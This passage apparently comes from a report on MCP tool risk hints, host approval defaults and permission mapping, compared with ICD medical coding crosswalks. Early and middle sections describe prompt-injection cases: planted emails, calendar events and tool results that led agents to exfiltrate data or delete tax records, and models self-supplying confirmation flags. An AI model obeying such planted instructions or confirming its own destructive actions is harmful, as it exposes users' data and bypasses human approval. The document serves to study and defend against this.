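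Suppose an agent has `search_emails` and a `fetch_page` tool that opens web addresses. An attacker emails the user instructions to look up a bank statement and open a web address that contains the account number. Searching the inbox exposes the agent to both the private data and the attacker's instructions. `fetch_page` then sends the account number to the attacker's server when it requests the address. Both tools could accurately carry `readOnlyHint: true`, since neither is meant to change anything, and a host that allows all read-only tools would run them without asking the user for approval.

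Researchers have demonstrated a similar attack with a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The code tool was the most dangerous part, and it would have been just as dangerous if built into the host. MCP makes such chains easier to assemble because users connect servers from different developers. A mail server's developer can't know whether the user will also connect a tool that opens web pages.

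An experiment in *When Neither Side Confirms* shows how a harmless-looking read can lead to a harmful action. The user asked an agent to list some notes and delete one called "old draft". The listing tool, which was accurately labeled read-only, returned the titles along with a planted instruction to also delete the user's 2025 tax records. Four of the five models tested deleted the tax records in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth never did. These were low-cost models on a small test server, in setups that didn't ask for approval, so the rate is weak evidence about stronger models or more cautious hosts.

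Combinations of tool calls can also cause harm without an attacker. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* describes an agent that has 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Each booking is within budget, but together they exceed it. The agent cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. No label on either tool could have revealed the problem, because it depended on the combined price.

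A host can track what happens during a session and tighten its checks after the agent reads something risky. But its developers first need to know which tools read private data, which return text from strangers and which can send data out, and they can't learn this from the four hints.

### The case for few labels and the case for more

MCP's developers have kept the vocabulary small on purpose. They suggest that a new label should change something a host does. Jonathan Hefner, one of the project's maintainers, objected to an early proposal because he couldn't see how a client would behave differently when it received the labels. The existing hints meet this standard because a host can respond to them by skipping a prompt, showing a warning, retrying a call or examining the output more closely.

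Labeling also takes work that many developers don't do. Anthropic reports that missing annotations account for 30% of server rejections from its directory, more than any other reason, even though the rule requires only a read-only or a destructive hint. If there were more labels to fill in, developers might leave more of them blank or answer more carelessly. More labels also wouldn't stop a malicious developer from labeling tools falsely.

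There is also limited evidence that users would notice more labels. Model Context Protocol reports that no MCP client lets users filter tools by hint or shows hints in approval prompts. The nearest equivalent in use is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users turn on. Organizations can already attach their own fields to a tool, but general-purpose hosts will ignore fields they don't recognize.

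The protocol still has only four risk hints, and companies that run many MCP servers want more. GitHub and OpenAI jointly proposed labels for trust and sensitivity after running into gaps in practice. Microsoft has also added a private label, and OpenAI has given the existing hints its own definitions. To interpret the hints correctly, a host developer therefore has to know which company's definitions the server's author followed.

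StackOne computes its hints from information its developers already record, so a finer set of hints would not necessarily require them to answer more questions for every tool. This makes the low rate of labeling a weaker objection than it seems. A label for private data would also pass Hefner's test, because a host could ask before private reads and allow public ones. Agreeing on what counts as private is harder. A customer's phone number in a sales database may be routine for the sales team and confidential to the customer, but a server's author has to choose one label for both.

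## How agent software turns labels into permission decisions

A host has at most four hints about a tool and has to turn them into "allow", "ask" or "never". The same combination of hints can fit several permission categories, so the host's developers need a rule for choosing among them. Most of the popular open-source hosts avoid this problem by not using the hints.

### What hosts do by default

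*When Neither Side Confirms* covers 41 open-source hosts, mostly the best-known projects of their kind. Of these, 25 are applications such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 are software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build their own agents. For each host, an AI coding agent traced the source code from the model's request to the point where the host forwards the call, assuming default settings.

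| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Hosts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 32 | Cline, Goose, LibreChat, n8n, all 16 SDKs |
| Ask before calls, with a few exceptions | 7 | VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed, Crush |
| Decide from the hints | 1 | Codex CLI |
| Let a language model decide | 1 | Qwen Code |

Sixteen of the 25 applications have no approval step, though some of them have narrower checks. Cherry Studio, for example, prompts the user only for certain tools on its bundled file server, so a delete tool on a server the user has added runs without a prompt. SDKs mostly leave approval to application developers. Seven of the 16 SDKs include an approval option that is off by default, five offer a general hook where a developer can insert a check, and four offer neither.

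On 39 of the 41 hosts, declaring a tool destructive changes nothing, because the host either prompts the user for approval anyway or ignores the label. A server's author can therefore label every deletion tool correctly without giving most users any more protection.

Other evidence suggests that approval steps are uncommon. *When Neither Side Confirms* cites a broader survey by Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, who found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of the MCP client applications they examined on GitHub. That is close to the share here, where nine of 25 applications (36%) have either a prompt or a model that decides.

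### Skipping the prompt for read-only tools

The simplest way to use the hints is to let read-only tools run and ask the user about the rest. *When Neither Side Confirms* found that VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asks before ordinary MCP calls unless the tool is marked read-only. VS Code can run an agent through several "harnesses", the software that manages the model and its tool calls. According to Microsoft's current documentation, *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, `readOnlyHint` affects confirmation only in the Local harness, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027. In that harness, `openWorldHint` also affects whether the user has to confirm a tool's result after the call.

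According to the documentation, server authors should not assume that `readOnlyHint` bypasses approval in the Copilot harness, and "Tool annotations describe behavior, not permission grants." Approval depends on the session's permission level, the organization's policy and what the user has already approved. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes three permission levels. "Manual permissions", the default, prompts the user about any action their settings don't already approve. "Assisted permissions" uses a language model to judge each call and prompts the user about those the model does not approve. "Allow all" runs everything.

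This design avoids some of the problems with the hints, but users can still create a coarse mapping themselves. VS Code lets them approve a single tool or, with one checkbox, every tool on a server. A user who checks the box for a mail server to stop prompts about searches also approves sending and deleting mail. The four hints would at least have separated the searches from the deletions.

VS Code checks each terminal command separately because a single tool runs them all, and a decision about that tool would cover both listing files and erasing them. By default, the editor runs common read-only commands without asking and requests approval for risky ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. Users can add rules for other commands, but even the strictest rule can only require approval, not forbid a command. Microsoft describes this automatic approval as a convenience rather than a security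 boundary, partly because the editor can parse complicated commands incorrectly.

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, also distinguishes reading files from changing them. According to GitHub's documentation, it searches and reads files automatically but asks before it edits them or runs destructive commands. This protects files from unwanted changes, but the agent can still read private documents without approval.

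### How Codex CLI combines the hints

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses three of the four hints. According to *When Neither Side Confirms*, it runs a call without prompting the user if the tool is marked read-only and not destructive, or if the tool is marked non-destructive and closed-world. It prompts the user before calling any other tool.

OpenAI's documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, confirms the part of the rule about destructive tools. A tool with a destructive label always requires approval, even if it also has a read-only label. Under the MCP specification, the destructive label has no meaning on a read-only tool, so a host could ignore it. But if a tool has both labels, at least one is probably wrong, and asking for approval is safer.

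In February 2026, *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* (colby-oai, 2026) changed Codex's source code so that the destructive hint was enough to trigger a prompt. Before then, Codex ran tools marked both read-only and destructive without a prompt. After the change, it still ran tools with no hints without a prompt. The table compares the changed rule with the one in *When Neither Side Confirms*, which examined a later version.

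| Read-only | Destructive | Open-world | February 2026 | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any value | True | Any value | Ask | Ask |
| True | False | Any value | Run | Run |
| False | False | True | Ask | Ask |
| False | False | False | Run | Run |
| Missing | Missing | Missing | Run | Ask |

The last row matters most for unlabeled tools, which made up between a quarter and three fifths of the tools in the two registry measurements. The February version treated a missing label as permission, although hosts should assume the worst under the specification. Model Context Protocol notes that clients vary in how strictly they follow these cautious defaults.

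Whether Codex asks for permission before sending an email depends on how the mail server's author interpreted the definitions. The next table applies the later version of the rule to five ways of labeling the same `send_email` tool.

| Author's reasoning | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can unsend an email | False | True | True | Ask |
| An email only adds a message, but it reaches outsiders | False | False | True | Ask |
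| The server delivers only to colleagues, inside the company's network | False | False | False | Run |
| Sending changes nothing in the tool's own environment | True | False | True | Run |
| The author added no labels | Missing | Missing | Missing | Ask |

The first two authors disagree about what "destructive" means, but Codex asks for approval in both cases because it also checks `openWorldHint`. Combining hints can therefore protect a host from some disagreements between server authors.

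The protection fails for the internal mail server. MCP's developers accept that "external" can mean anything outside a company's network, so the author can accurately call the tool closed-world. Codex would then let the agent email the entire staff without asking. Because the label is accurate, a check for false labels would not find the problem. The fourth author's label is false by most readings, although Microsoft labels its own email tools read-only and non-destructive. Codex would send those messages without asking too.

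In the ten-tool example, the rule does better than the three simplified labels. Suppose the tools' developers mark folder and note creation as closed-world, and sending and paying as open-world. Codex then creates folders and notes freely and asks before it sends or pays, as the user's policy requires. If all four tools had only an "additive write" label, any rule would be wrong about at least two of them. But Codex still searches private mail and reads bank records without asking. It also asks about deletions that the policy forbids, because the rule has no "never" outcome. If the payment tool's developer regards the company's accounting system as a closed domain, Codex also makes payments without asking.

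Codex also has an optional "writes" mode. According to *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive* (Vaughan, 2026), this mode checks only `readOnlyHint`. It would ask for approval before the agent uses the internal mail tool, because that tool is not read-only, but it would also ask before the agent creates a folder.

OpenAI lets users send approval requests to a second model, whose instructions include checking for data theft and destructive actions. This model reviews only actions that already need approval, so it cannot catch a harmful call that the hints exempt. The judge in VS Code's "Assisted permissions" avoids this problem by assessing every call, though Microsoft warns that it can make mistakes.

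### When the server has to ask

A server can itself ask the user for confirmation through elicitation, MCP's term for a question that the host relays. To measure how often servers do this, *When Neither Side Confirms* sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry and sorted their destructive tools into five tiers by the strongest confirmation the server provides.

| Tier | What the server does | Estimated share of destructive tools |
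|---|---|---|
| T0 | Runs the tool and does not declare it destructive | 70% |
| T1 | Declares the tool destructive but never asks | 20% |
| T2 | Accepts a confirmation that the model can give itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user, but proceeds if the host cannot relay the question | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, since the interval for T0 alone runs from 43% to 88%. A T1 label can protect the user only if the host acts on it, and most hosts don't.

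A T2 tool typically requires the argument `confirm=true`. The model fills in the arguments, so it can confirm its own action. When asked to delete a note, one model included the flag in its first call in 135 of 160 test runs, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user.

Tools rarely ask the user directly, and many that do can run without an answer. The researchers read every sampled repository that mentioned elicitation and found 168 tools that ask by default before a destructive action. If the host cannot relay the question, 38 refuse to run. The other 130 can still run, 100 if the model passes a flag and 30 without one.

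Servers and hosts often rely on each other to ask the user before a destructive tool call. One server, which connects agents to mapping software, skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves," according to its documentation. Most of the hosts in the study do not gate these calls. If one of them connects to a server that assumes it does, neither asks the user before the call runs.

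### Ignored labels and coarse labels

*When Neither Side Confirms* paired 269 sampled destructive tools with each host. The tool would run without any enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications, and in 74.9% of the pairs with all 41 hosts. In the study's tests with planted instructions, most of the models carried out deletions the user had not requested, which suggests that the lack of enforced approval matters in practice.

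These percentages count every host equally, however many people use it. They also depend on which hosts are included. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the 60.7% to 47.5%. The researchers coded those seven from documentation because the source code was not public.

Almost all of the 60.7% comes from hosts that ignore labels. The 16 applications with no approval step account for 64.0% of the pairs. In about 3.3% of pairs, the server asks the user or refuses, which leaves 60.7%. Eight applications (Codex CLI and the seven that ask before ordinary calls) make up 32.0% of the 25, and their prompts cover 31.9% of the pairs. Two of the eight, Codex CLI and VS Code, can skip a prompt because of a hint, but they hardly ever did so for the destructive tools in this sample.

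Coarse labels therefore explain very little of this particular gap, but the study could not have found the most obvious cases because it covers only destructive tools. `search_emails` is not destructive even by the study's broad definition. If the agent reads private mail against the user's policy, the 60.7% excludes that permission gap, even on a host that follows accurate labels exactly.

Better labels would not help a user whose host ignores them; that user needs a host that requests approval. Errors in labels matter once hosts act on them. Even if every host in the study requested approval for all tools not labeled safe, 5.4% of the pairs would still run without it. Labels would cause all of these remaining gaps, because some labels are false and others are true but too coarse. The total number of gaps could therefore fall while the share caused by labels rises.

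### Inferring categories from tool descriptions

A host can also use information from the server other than the hints. Yan's permission system does this through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the server. When the proxy discovers a tool, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5) assigns the tool its action types and other labels. The proxy stores these labels and applies the user's rules to them at each call. If the model's answer is invalid or its confidence is below 0.6, the proxy asks the user.

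Yan selected the 120 hand-labeled test tools from a collection of 538 tools on 36 MCP servers. The labelers saw the same written information as the model and did not run the tools or read their code. The test therefore measures how well the model interprets a tool's description, which may be wrong.

On the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the mapper's instructions, the mapper matched the full set of human action labels for 69.0% and the main action for 90.0%. It also labels data sensitivity, which none of the four MCP hints covers, so it gives the host information the hints don't provide. Its agreement with people on data sensitivity was 77.8%, lower than on the main action.

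Yan compared the model with three simpler methods on all 120 tools. The first expands broad read, write and admin scopes, the second looks for action words such as "delete", and the third copies the labels of the most similarly worded tool. The last column below, calculated from Yan's percentages, shows how many tools each method assigned the right main action but the wrong full set.

| Method | Full set matched | Main action matched | Main action only |
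|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% | 21 tools |
| Action words | 43.3% | 78.3% | 42 tools |
| Broad scopes | 16.7% | 75.8% | 71 tools |
| Most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% | 3 tools |

Broad scopes match the full set of actions for only 20 of the 120 tools, although they identify the main action almost as well as action words do. This is because there are only three scopes and each always expands into the same list, so the method can produce at most three different sets of actions. If "write" expands into creating, changing, deleting and sending, a tool that only creates notes also counts as one that deletes and sends.

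Main-action agreement hides these errors because it ignores missing and extra actions, but both can lead to wrong permission decisions. If the user forbids deletion, the extra "deleting" label stops the agent from creating a note. If the expansion leaves out deletion, a tool that both archives and deletes messages may run despite the rule. By contrast, when copying from a similar tool gets the full set of actions wrong, it usually gets the main action wrong too, so the two agreement figures are almost the same.

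Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each type of action to test how the model's errors would affect a user's rules. The mapper failed to block 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Because most tools fall outside any one category, the 4% may represent as many tools as the 14%.

Sending uncertain cases to the user helped only a little. The share of forbidden tools that could run without review fell from 14% to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. Only three of the 120 tools had confidence scores below the threshold, and the model made most of the dangerous errors with high confidence.

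The model was also inconsistent about difficult tools. Yan chose ten difficult tools and ten clear ones and had the model classify each tool ten times. The model labeled the clear tools the same way every time, but across runs it changed the action label for five of the difficult tools and the data sensitivity label for four. The proxy stores the model's first answer, which keeps the labels consistent for each user, but that answer may be wrong. Two users with identical rules and tools could also get different permission decisions because their stored answers differ.

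Yan concludes that the mapper is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. It classifies a tool before any call, so a harmless database query and one that erases a table get the same category if they go through the same tool. It also relies on text from the server, which could be deliberately misleading. Yan did not test that case.

### OAuth scopes as coarse permissions

Online services faced a similar problem before agents existed. The OAuth standard lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The user consents to one or more scopes, such as reading contacts or managing files, and the service issues a token that carries those scopes. A scope is more than a hint because the service refuses calls outside it, but the service cannot distinguish wanted from unwanted actions within the scope.

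*Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, but not the details implied by the user's task. If a user asks an agent to pay a 50-euro electricity bill, a transfer scope also covers other recipients and amounts. The service cannot tell the requested payment from one that an attacker induced the agent to make.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub. A coding assistant that has a classic access token with the `repo` scope can use some 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, on every repository the user can access. It needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository. An attacker who plants instructions in a public repository can try to make the assistant use the rest of that access, for example to copy private code.

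Software can choose the narrowest scopes that are sufficient for a task. MiniScope, a system from 2025, does this with the scopes of ten applications. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) describes how MiniScope works out which scopes contain others and then selects a set that minimizes a cost function. Such a system can choose only from the scopes a service offers. If a service has one scope for all its mail, the system cannot use scopes to restrict the agent to a single folder.

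"Narrowest" can also have more than one meaning. Xu analyzed Google's and Microsoft's tables of the permissions that authorize each operation. An agent could read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, with either of two scopes. The `bigquery` scope covers 286 operations across 10 services, including writes, while the `cloud-platform.read-only` scope covers 565 operations across 27 services. Neither scope contains the other. A host that sorts permissions by read and write would choose the second, letting the agent read from many more services, though a user mainly worried about private data might prefer the first.

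Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks had no single smallest set of permissions, compared with 3.2% of similar tasks at Google. Xu generated the tasks from the way each company groups its operations, so the figures don't show how often agents face this choice.

Microsoft rates almost every permission on a four-level scale, but like the MCP hints, the scale groups together permissions that differ in ways a careful user would want to know about. In the two modes with the most data, 67.4% and 74.4% of competing pairs had the same level. One task can be done with either a permission that reaches 355 operations or one that reaches 11, and both are rated level four. Among pairs in which one option strictly contained the other, about 61% had equal ratings.

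Services can offer finer scopes, as GitHub already does. A token limited to reading one repository would have been enough for the assistant that summarizes issues and would have kept the attacker out of the private code. But if the user next asks the assistant to fix a failing build, it needs write permission, and a later task may involve another repository. As Parkinson and colleagues point out, each extension requires another approval, and users who want the work to continue are likely to grant more access than the work requires.

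## What crosswalks between medical coding systems lose

Hospitals and insurers had to map coarse categories to fine ones long before AI agents' tools had risk labels. They record each diagnosis as a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains, and use these codes for billing, research and tracking disease. On 1 October 2015, US health services switched from ICD-9-CM, the American version of the ninth revision, to the much more detailed ICD-10-CM. They still had decades of records in the old codes and payment software that accepted only those codes, so they needed translations in both directions.

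Translating an old, coarse code into a new, finer one is like the host's task of turning a risk label into a permission category. A server's author, who reduces what a tool does to a few hints, does something closer to translating a new code into an old one.

### The General Equivalence Mappings

US health agencies published the official translations as the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs), which consist of two files. One lists plausible ICD-10-CM counterparts for every ICD-9-CM code, and the other lists plausible ICD-9-CM counterparts for every ICD-10-CM code. Reversing one file does not produce the other. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* (Caskey, Abutahoun et al., 2018) reports that the first file maps to only 24% of the ICD-10-CM codes, and the second to only 70% of the ICD-9-CM codes.

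The guide to the files, the National Center for Health Statistics' *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), uses "crosswalk" only for a simple one-to-one table. It warns that the GEMs are instead reference lists, from which users are supposed to build their own table for a particular purpose. Each row contains a source code, a target code and five digits.

| Digit | Name | Meaning |
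|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approximate | 1 if the target does not have the same meaning as the source |
| 2 | No map | 1 if the other system has no corresponding code |
| 3 | Combination | 1 if it takes several target codes together to express the source |
| 4 | Scenario | Which version of the source's meaning the row belongs to |
| 5 | Choice list | Which part of that version the row expresses |

The last two digits matter only for combinations. For example, the ICD-10-CM code T42.2X1A covers accidental poisoning by either of two families of drugs, while ICD-9-CM has a separate code for each family and another for the accident. The file therefore has two scenarios, one per family, each with a choice list for the drug and another for the accident. A valid translation takes one code from every choice list in a single scenario. The ICD-9-CM code for losing both feet in an accident has one scenario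 with two choice lists, one for each foot. Each list has one code for a complete amputation and one for a partial amputation, so there are four valid translations.

This format distinguishes alternative codes from codes that apply together, and a permission crosswalk needs the same distinction. If a host's table lists "reading private data" and "sending" for a tool, the tool might do only one of them, or it might do both, as `forward_email` does. If a policy forbids either action, the host should block a tool that does both, but for a tool that does only one, it still has to find out which.

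The no-map flag lets anyone translating a record see that the target system lacks a category. ICD-10-CM has codes for underdosing, which means taking less of a drug than prescribed, and ICD-9-CM has no equivalent. The file lists each underdosing code with the flag on and no target. MCP has no such flag to show that a category is missing for a tool that spends money.

The approximate flag is less informative because it is on for most entries. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* reports that it is on for more than 90% of entries in the 2009 file that maps new codes to old. The flag can be on even when two codes have nearly the same name. For example, both systems have a code for yeast infections at "other" urogenital sites, but ICD-10-CM has separate codes for some of those sites, so its "other" code covers fewer of them.

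### Following a code in both directions

ICD-9-CM code 599.72 is microscopic hematuria, blood in the urine that is visible only under a microscope. ICD-10-CM divides the condition into benign essential, asymptomatic and other microscopic hematuria. The forward file lists all three and marks each as approximate. A coder needs the patient's record to choose among them because, as the National Center for Health Statistics puts it, the old code "cannot be made to describe detail it does not have".

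The correct candidates for a source code can also change even when the code itself does not. The National Center for Health Statistics' 2015 edition of the guide lists only two candidates for 599.72, because ICD-10-CM had not yet separated asymptomatic cases from the others. A hospital that built its table in 2015 and never updated it would still map records to a category that has since been split.

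Translating a code into another system and back can add a detail that nobody recorded. Boyd, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Metrics and tools for consistent cohort discovery and financial analyses*, give the example of a benign breast tumor whose side is unspecified (D24.9 in ICD-10-CM). It translates to the only ICD-9-CM code for benign breast tumors, which the ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM file they used maps only to D24.1, a tumor of the right breast. The final code looks more precise than the original record and doesn't show that the side came from the file.

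For procedures, the difference between the two directions can be large. In *ICD-10 procedure codes produce transition challenges*, Boyd, Li and colleagues trace the old code 45.16, an endoscopy of the upper digestive tract with a biopsy. The forward file maps it to six new codes, while the backward file maps 20 new codes to it, including those six. A researcher who uses only the forward file to find these procedures in newer records will miss 14 codes. One of the six, a diagnostic drainage of the esophagus, is also linked in both directions to a different old code, so following every link brings in procedures the researcher was not looking for.

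A host's developer can run the same test on a permission crosswalk. The developer starts with the category "reading private data", lists every label that a tool in that category might carry, and looks up the category the host's table assigns to each label. If the table maps "read-only" to "reading public data", the round trip has changed the category.

### How much of the mapping is tangled

Boyd and colleagues treated the two diagnosis files as a network and sorted every ICD-10-CM code into one of five types. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

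| Type | Relationship to ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM codes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The two codes translate only into each other | 4,127 | 5.9% |
| Class-to-subclass | One new code covers several old ones | 536 | 0.8% |
| Subclass-to-class | Several new codes fall under one old one | 7,478 | 10.7% |
| Convoluted | The links are not reciprocal and lead on to other codes | 57,013 | 81.7% |
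| No mapping | No counterpart | 669 | 1.0% |

The chapters on injuries and their external causes contain two thirds of all ICD-10-CM diagnosis codes and 41,745 of the convoluted ones. In the injury chapter alone, 39,869 new codes map to 1,995 old ones. Outside these two chapters, the share of codes that are convoluted falls to about 66%.

The share is much lower among the old codes in actual use. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) reports that Boyd's group found convoluted mappings for 36% of the diagnosis codes and 55% of the procedure codes in 2010 Illinois records from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Because the share depends on what is counted, an audit of agent tools would have to state whether it counts labels, tools or calls.

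A convoluted mapping can still give a sensible translation. Caskey and colleagues had four physicians examine 295 codes that internists use, including 235 frequently used convoluted codes and 60 that were the most common of the simpler types. The physicians considered 56% of the translations clinically consistent. Another 18% had overlapping categories that left it unclear which new code to use, 13% had changed in meaning, and 12% had lost clinically important information. For instance, "angina decubitus", chest pain that occurs while lying down, became "other forms of angina pectoris", and pain in multiple joints became pain in an unspecified joint.

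Even these judgments were uncertain. The physicians' initial agreement was only 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.89 after they discussed the codes they disagreed on. A count of convoluted codes, like the entropy scores described earlier, identifies entries that need review, but people who understand the categories have to decide which losses matter.

It is a mistake to trust a mapping because it looks simple. In *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification*, Nikiema, Thiam and colleagues (2024) mapped the ICD-10-CM codes they needed for a Boston hospital's records to ICD-11, the newest revision. Of 29,172 codes, 24,792 (85%) had exactly one target, 3,453 had several and 927 had none.

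A code can map to a single target and still lose meaning. Where a detailed code had no mapping, the researchers used the mapping of its parent category. Whooping cough with pneumonia and without pneumonia both became "whooping cough, unspecified". Each has one target, so both look unproblematic in the count, although the translated code no longer shows whether the patient had pneumonia. A host's rule that maps every read-only tool to "allow" would also score perfectly by this measure.

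Nikiema and colleagues then used both sets of codes to calculate the Charlson index, which weights a patient's chronic illnesses to predict the risk of death. The average score rose from 1.78 to 1.92, even though the patients and their diagnoses were the same. The correlation between the old and new scores was 0.74, so many individual patients' scores must have changed.

### Forcing one target per code

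Payment software built for ICD-9-CM could not process a list of possible codes, so the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) issued separate Reimbursement Mappings that gave one translation for each ICD-10-CM code. These mappings were a temporary aid. Caskey and colleagues chose the GEMs for their study because CMS had updated the Reimbursement Mappings only in 2015 and 2016.

The GEMs guide uses toxic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by a poisonous substance, to show how to choose one code from several candidates. ICD-10-CM has one code for the disorder (G92), which corresponds to three codes in ICD-9-CM, and the codes' meanings do not determine which of the three to use. The National Center for Health Statistics suggests choosing the code with the closest description or the one that appears most often in old records, and documenting the rule so that everyone applies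 it consistently. If the payment software treats all three old codes alike, any of them can be used.

A host that assigns each label its most likely permission category does the same thing. This is harmless if the policy treats all the candidate categories alike. Otherwise, it matters that the rarer ones never appear in the output. In the earlier example of a week with 200 public reads and 4 private ones, a host that treats every read-only call as a public read classifies about 98% of them correctly, but its errors are all private reads that run without the user's approval.

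A consistent choice helps a payment system because identical claims receive the same payment, and an accountant can estimate the total error and correct for it. A consistent permission rule also makes the same mistake every time, but if that mistake lets an agent read a user's mail, no later adjustment compensates the user.

### When safety statistics changed

Health agencies use the same codes to monitor whether patients come to harm, so a poor translation can make care look safer or more dangerous than it is. Patient Safety Indicators, for example, count adverse events in hospitals, such as errors in blood transfusions. Boyd, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Challenges and remediation for Patient Safety Indicators in the transition to ICD-10-CM*, compared the old definitions of 23 indicators with the new codes CMS had proposed and estimated the effects for 38,644 patients. They predicted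 substantial reporting errors for five indicators and smaller inaccuracies for 15 others, even if the number of adverse events stayed the same.

One of the difficult indicators counts accidental punctures and cuts. The old codes classify them by procedure and the new ones by organ, which could lead to under-reporting, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ICD-10 switch may raise issues for adverse event reporting*. More detail in the new system does not help if it describes a different aspect of the event. The study forecast problems from the mappings, so it identifies where errors could arise but does not measure how many hospitals made them.

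In *Trends in Severe Maternal Morbidity in the US*, Hirai, Owens and colleagues (2022) studied life-threatening complications in almost 6 million hospital deliveries from 2012 to 2019. They estimated the sudden change at the switch between coding systems separately from the long-term trend.

| Measure | Change at the switch, per 10,000 deliveries |
|---|---|
| All complications | −3.2 (not statistically significant) |
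| Disseminated intravascular coagulation, a clotting disorder | −7.9 |
| Eclampsia, seizures linked to high blood pressure in pregnancy | +4.3 |
| Air and thrombotic embolism | +1.2 |
| Fluid in the lungs or acute heart failure | +1.0 |
| Severe anesthesia complications | −0.7 |
| Heart failure or arrest during surgery | −0.6 |

The overall rate changed much less than some of its parts. The recorded rate of the clotting disorder fell by almost a third between 2015 and 2016, from 28.2 to 19.8 per 10,000, while eclampsia temporarily appeared more common. Two comparisons suggest that the codes were responsible. The two complications whose codes translated one-to-one showed no significant jump, and neither did deaths in hospital, which researchers can count without diagnosis codes.

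An earlier study, using an older list of codes, had found that the overall rate fell by 6 per 10,000 at the switch. Hirai and colleagues rebuilt the list by mapping codes in both directions. They added 83 codes from the new system and 23 from the old one that the earlier list had missed, and removed 16 new and 11 old codes that did not fit. With the rebuilt list, the estimated change over the same years was zero, with a margin of error of about 4 per 10,000 either way. The earlier fall was probably due to a gap in the crosswalk rather than an improvement in mothers' health.

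*Adverse drug reactions in hospitals* (Ascenção, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) reports 162,985 hospital episodes with an adverse drug reaction in Portugal between 2010 and 2018, about 1% of all episodes. Portugal switched coding systems around the start of 2017. The old system recorded drug reactions with supplementary codes for external causes, and the forward mapping, from old codes to new, gave no new codes for them. The researchers therefore mapped backwards from the new drug codes and refined the list by hand. They acknowledge that the list may still miss underdosing and the late effects of drugs.

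They conclude that hospital records remain usable, partly because the patients looked similar before and after the change. For example, 46.12% were male in both periods, and 8.70% died in hospital before the change and 8.75% after. But a crosswalk can miss many cases without altering the average patient. The yearly rate of recorded reactions fell from 193.3 per 100,000 people in 2016 to 171.5 in 2017. It had already begun to fall before the new codes took full effect, so the crosswalk cannot explain the whole decline, but it may explain some of it.

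### When little changed

Many statistics changed little in the US transition. Kusnoor and colleagues describe a study of one million patients in the veterans' health system, in which the recorded frequency of 34 chronic conditions was largely consistent. Among the exceptions, recorded rates of Alzheimer's disease and spinal cord injury rose, while those of HIV/AIDS and arthritis fell. Another study compared seriously ill older adults identified with the old codes and with the new ones, and found no significant difference in costs, use of health care or deaths. Among hospital patients insured by Medicare, the program for older people, sudden changes in recorded conditions ranged from an 8.9% fall in cardiac arrhythmias to a 10.9% rise in psychoses.

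Researchers often could not tell what had caused a jump. The mapping may have been wrong, the new codes may have described the condition better, or coders may have made mistakes while they learned the system. Portuguese coders surveyed in *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?* reported a temporary decline in coding quality, which supports the last explanation. It would therefore be wrong to blame the crosswalk for every break in a trend.

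Hripcsak and colleagues tested how mapping affects which patients are selected for research. In *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts*, they translated nine lists of ICD-9-CM codes into SNOMED CT, a detailed vocabulary for clinical records, and applied the translated lists to patient data mapped to the same vocabulary. According to *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*, the translation generally did not have a large effect on which patients the lists selected.

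Fortin, Reps and Ryan (2022), in *Adaptation and validation of a coding algorithm for the Charlson Comorbidity Index*, found a similar result for the Charlson index, but their data also show that an overall score can hide disagreements about individual codes. They translated the index's code lists into SNOMED CT and had clinical experts revise them. The two versions disagreed on 700 of 5,348 codes (13.1%). Even so, the average score of Medicaid patients in 2013 changed only from 3.60 to 3.75, and both versions predicted deaths within a year about equally well.

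The difference was much larger for dementia, one of the 17 conditions in the index. The translated list identified 36,021 of those Medicaid patients as having dementia, compared with 26,351 for the original list, an increase of 37%. Some of the additional patients may well have had dementia, because the experts had kept codes they considered relevant. A researcher who needs the average can use either list, but the choice affects thousands of people when a doctor uses the list to decide which patients to examine for dementia.

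### Maps that look beyond the code

Some medical maps avoid guessing by using other information about the patient. The US National Library of Medicine publishes a map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM in which a term can have several targets, each with a rule about the patient's age, sex or other conditions. Infertility, for example, has one ICD-10-CM code for men and another for women. Software can choose between them if the patient's sex is in the record. If a necessary fact is missing, an interactive version of the map can prompt the person entering the diagnosis to supply it.

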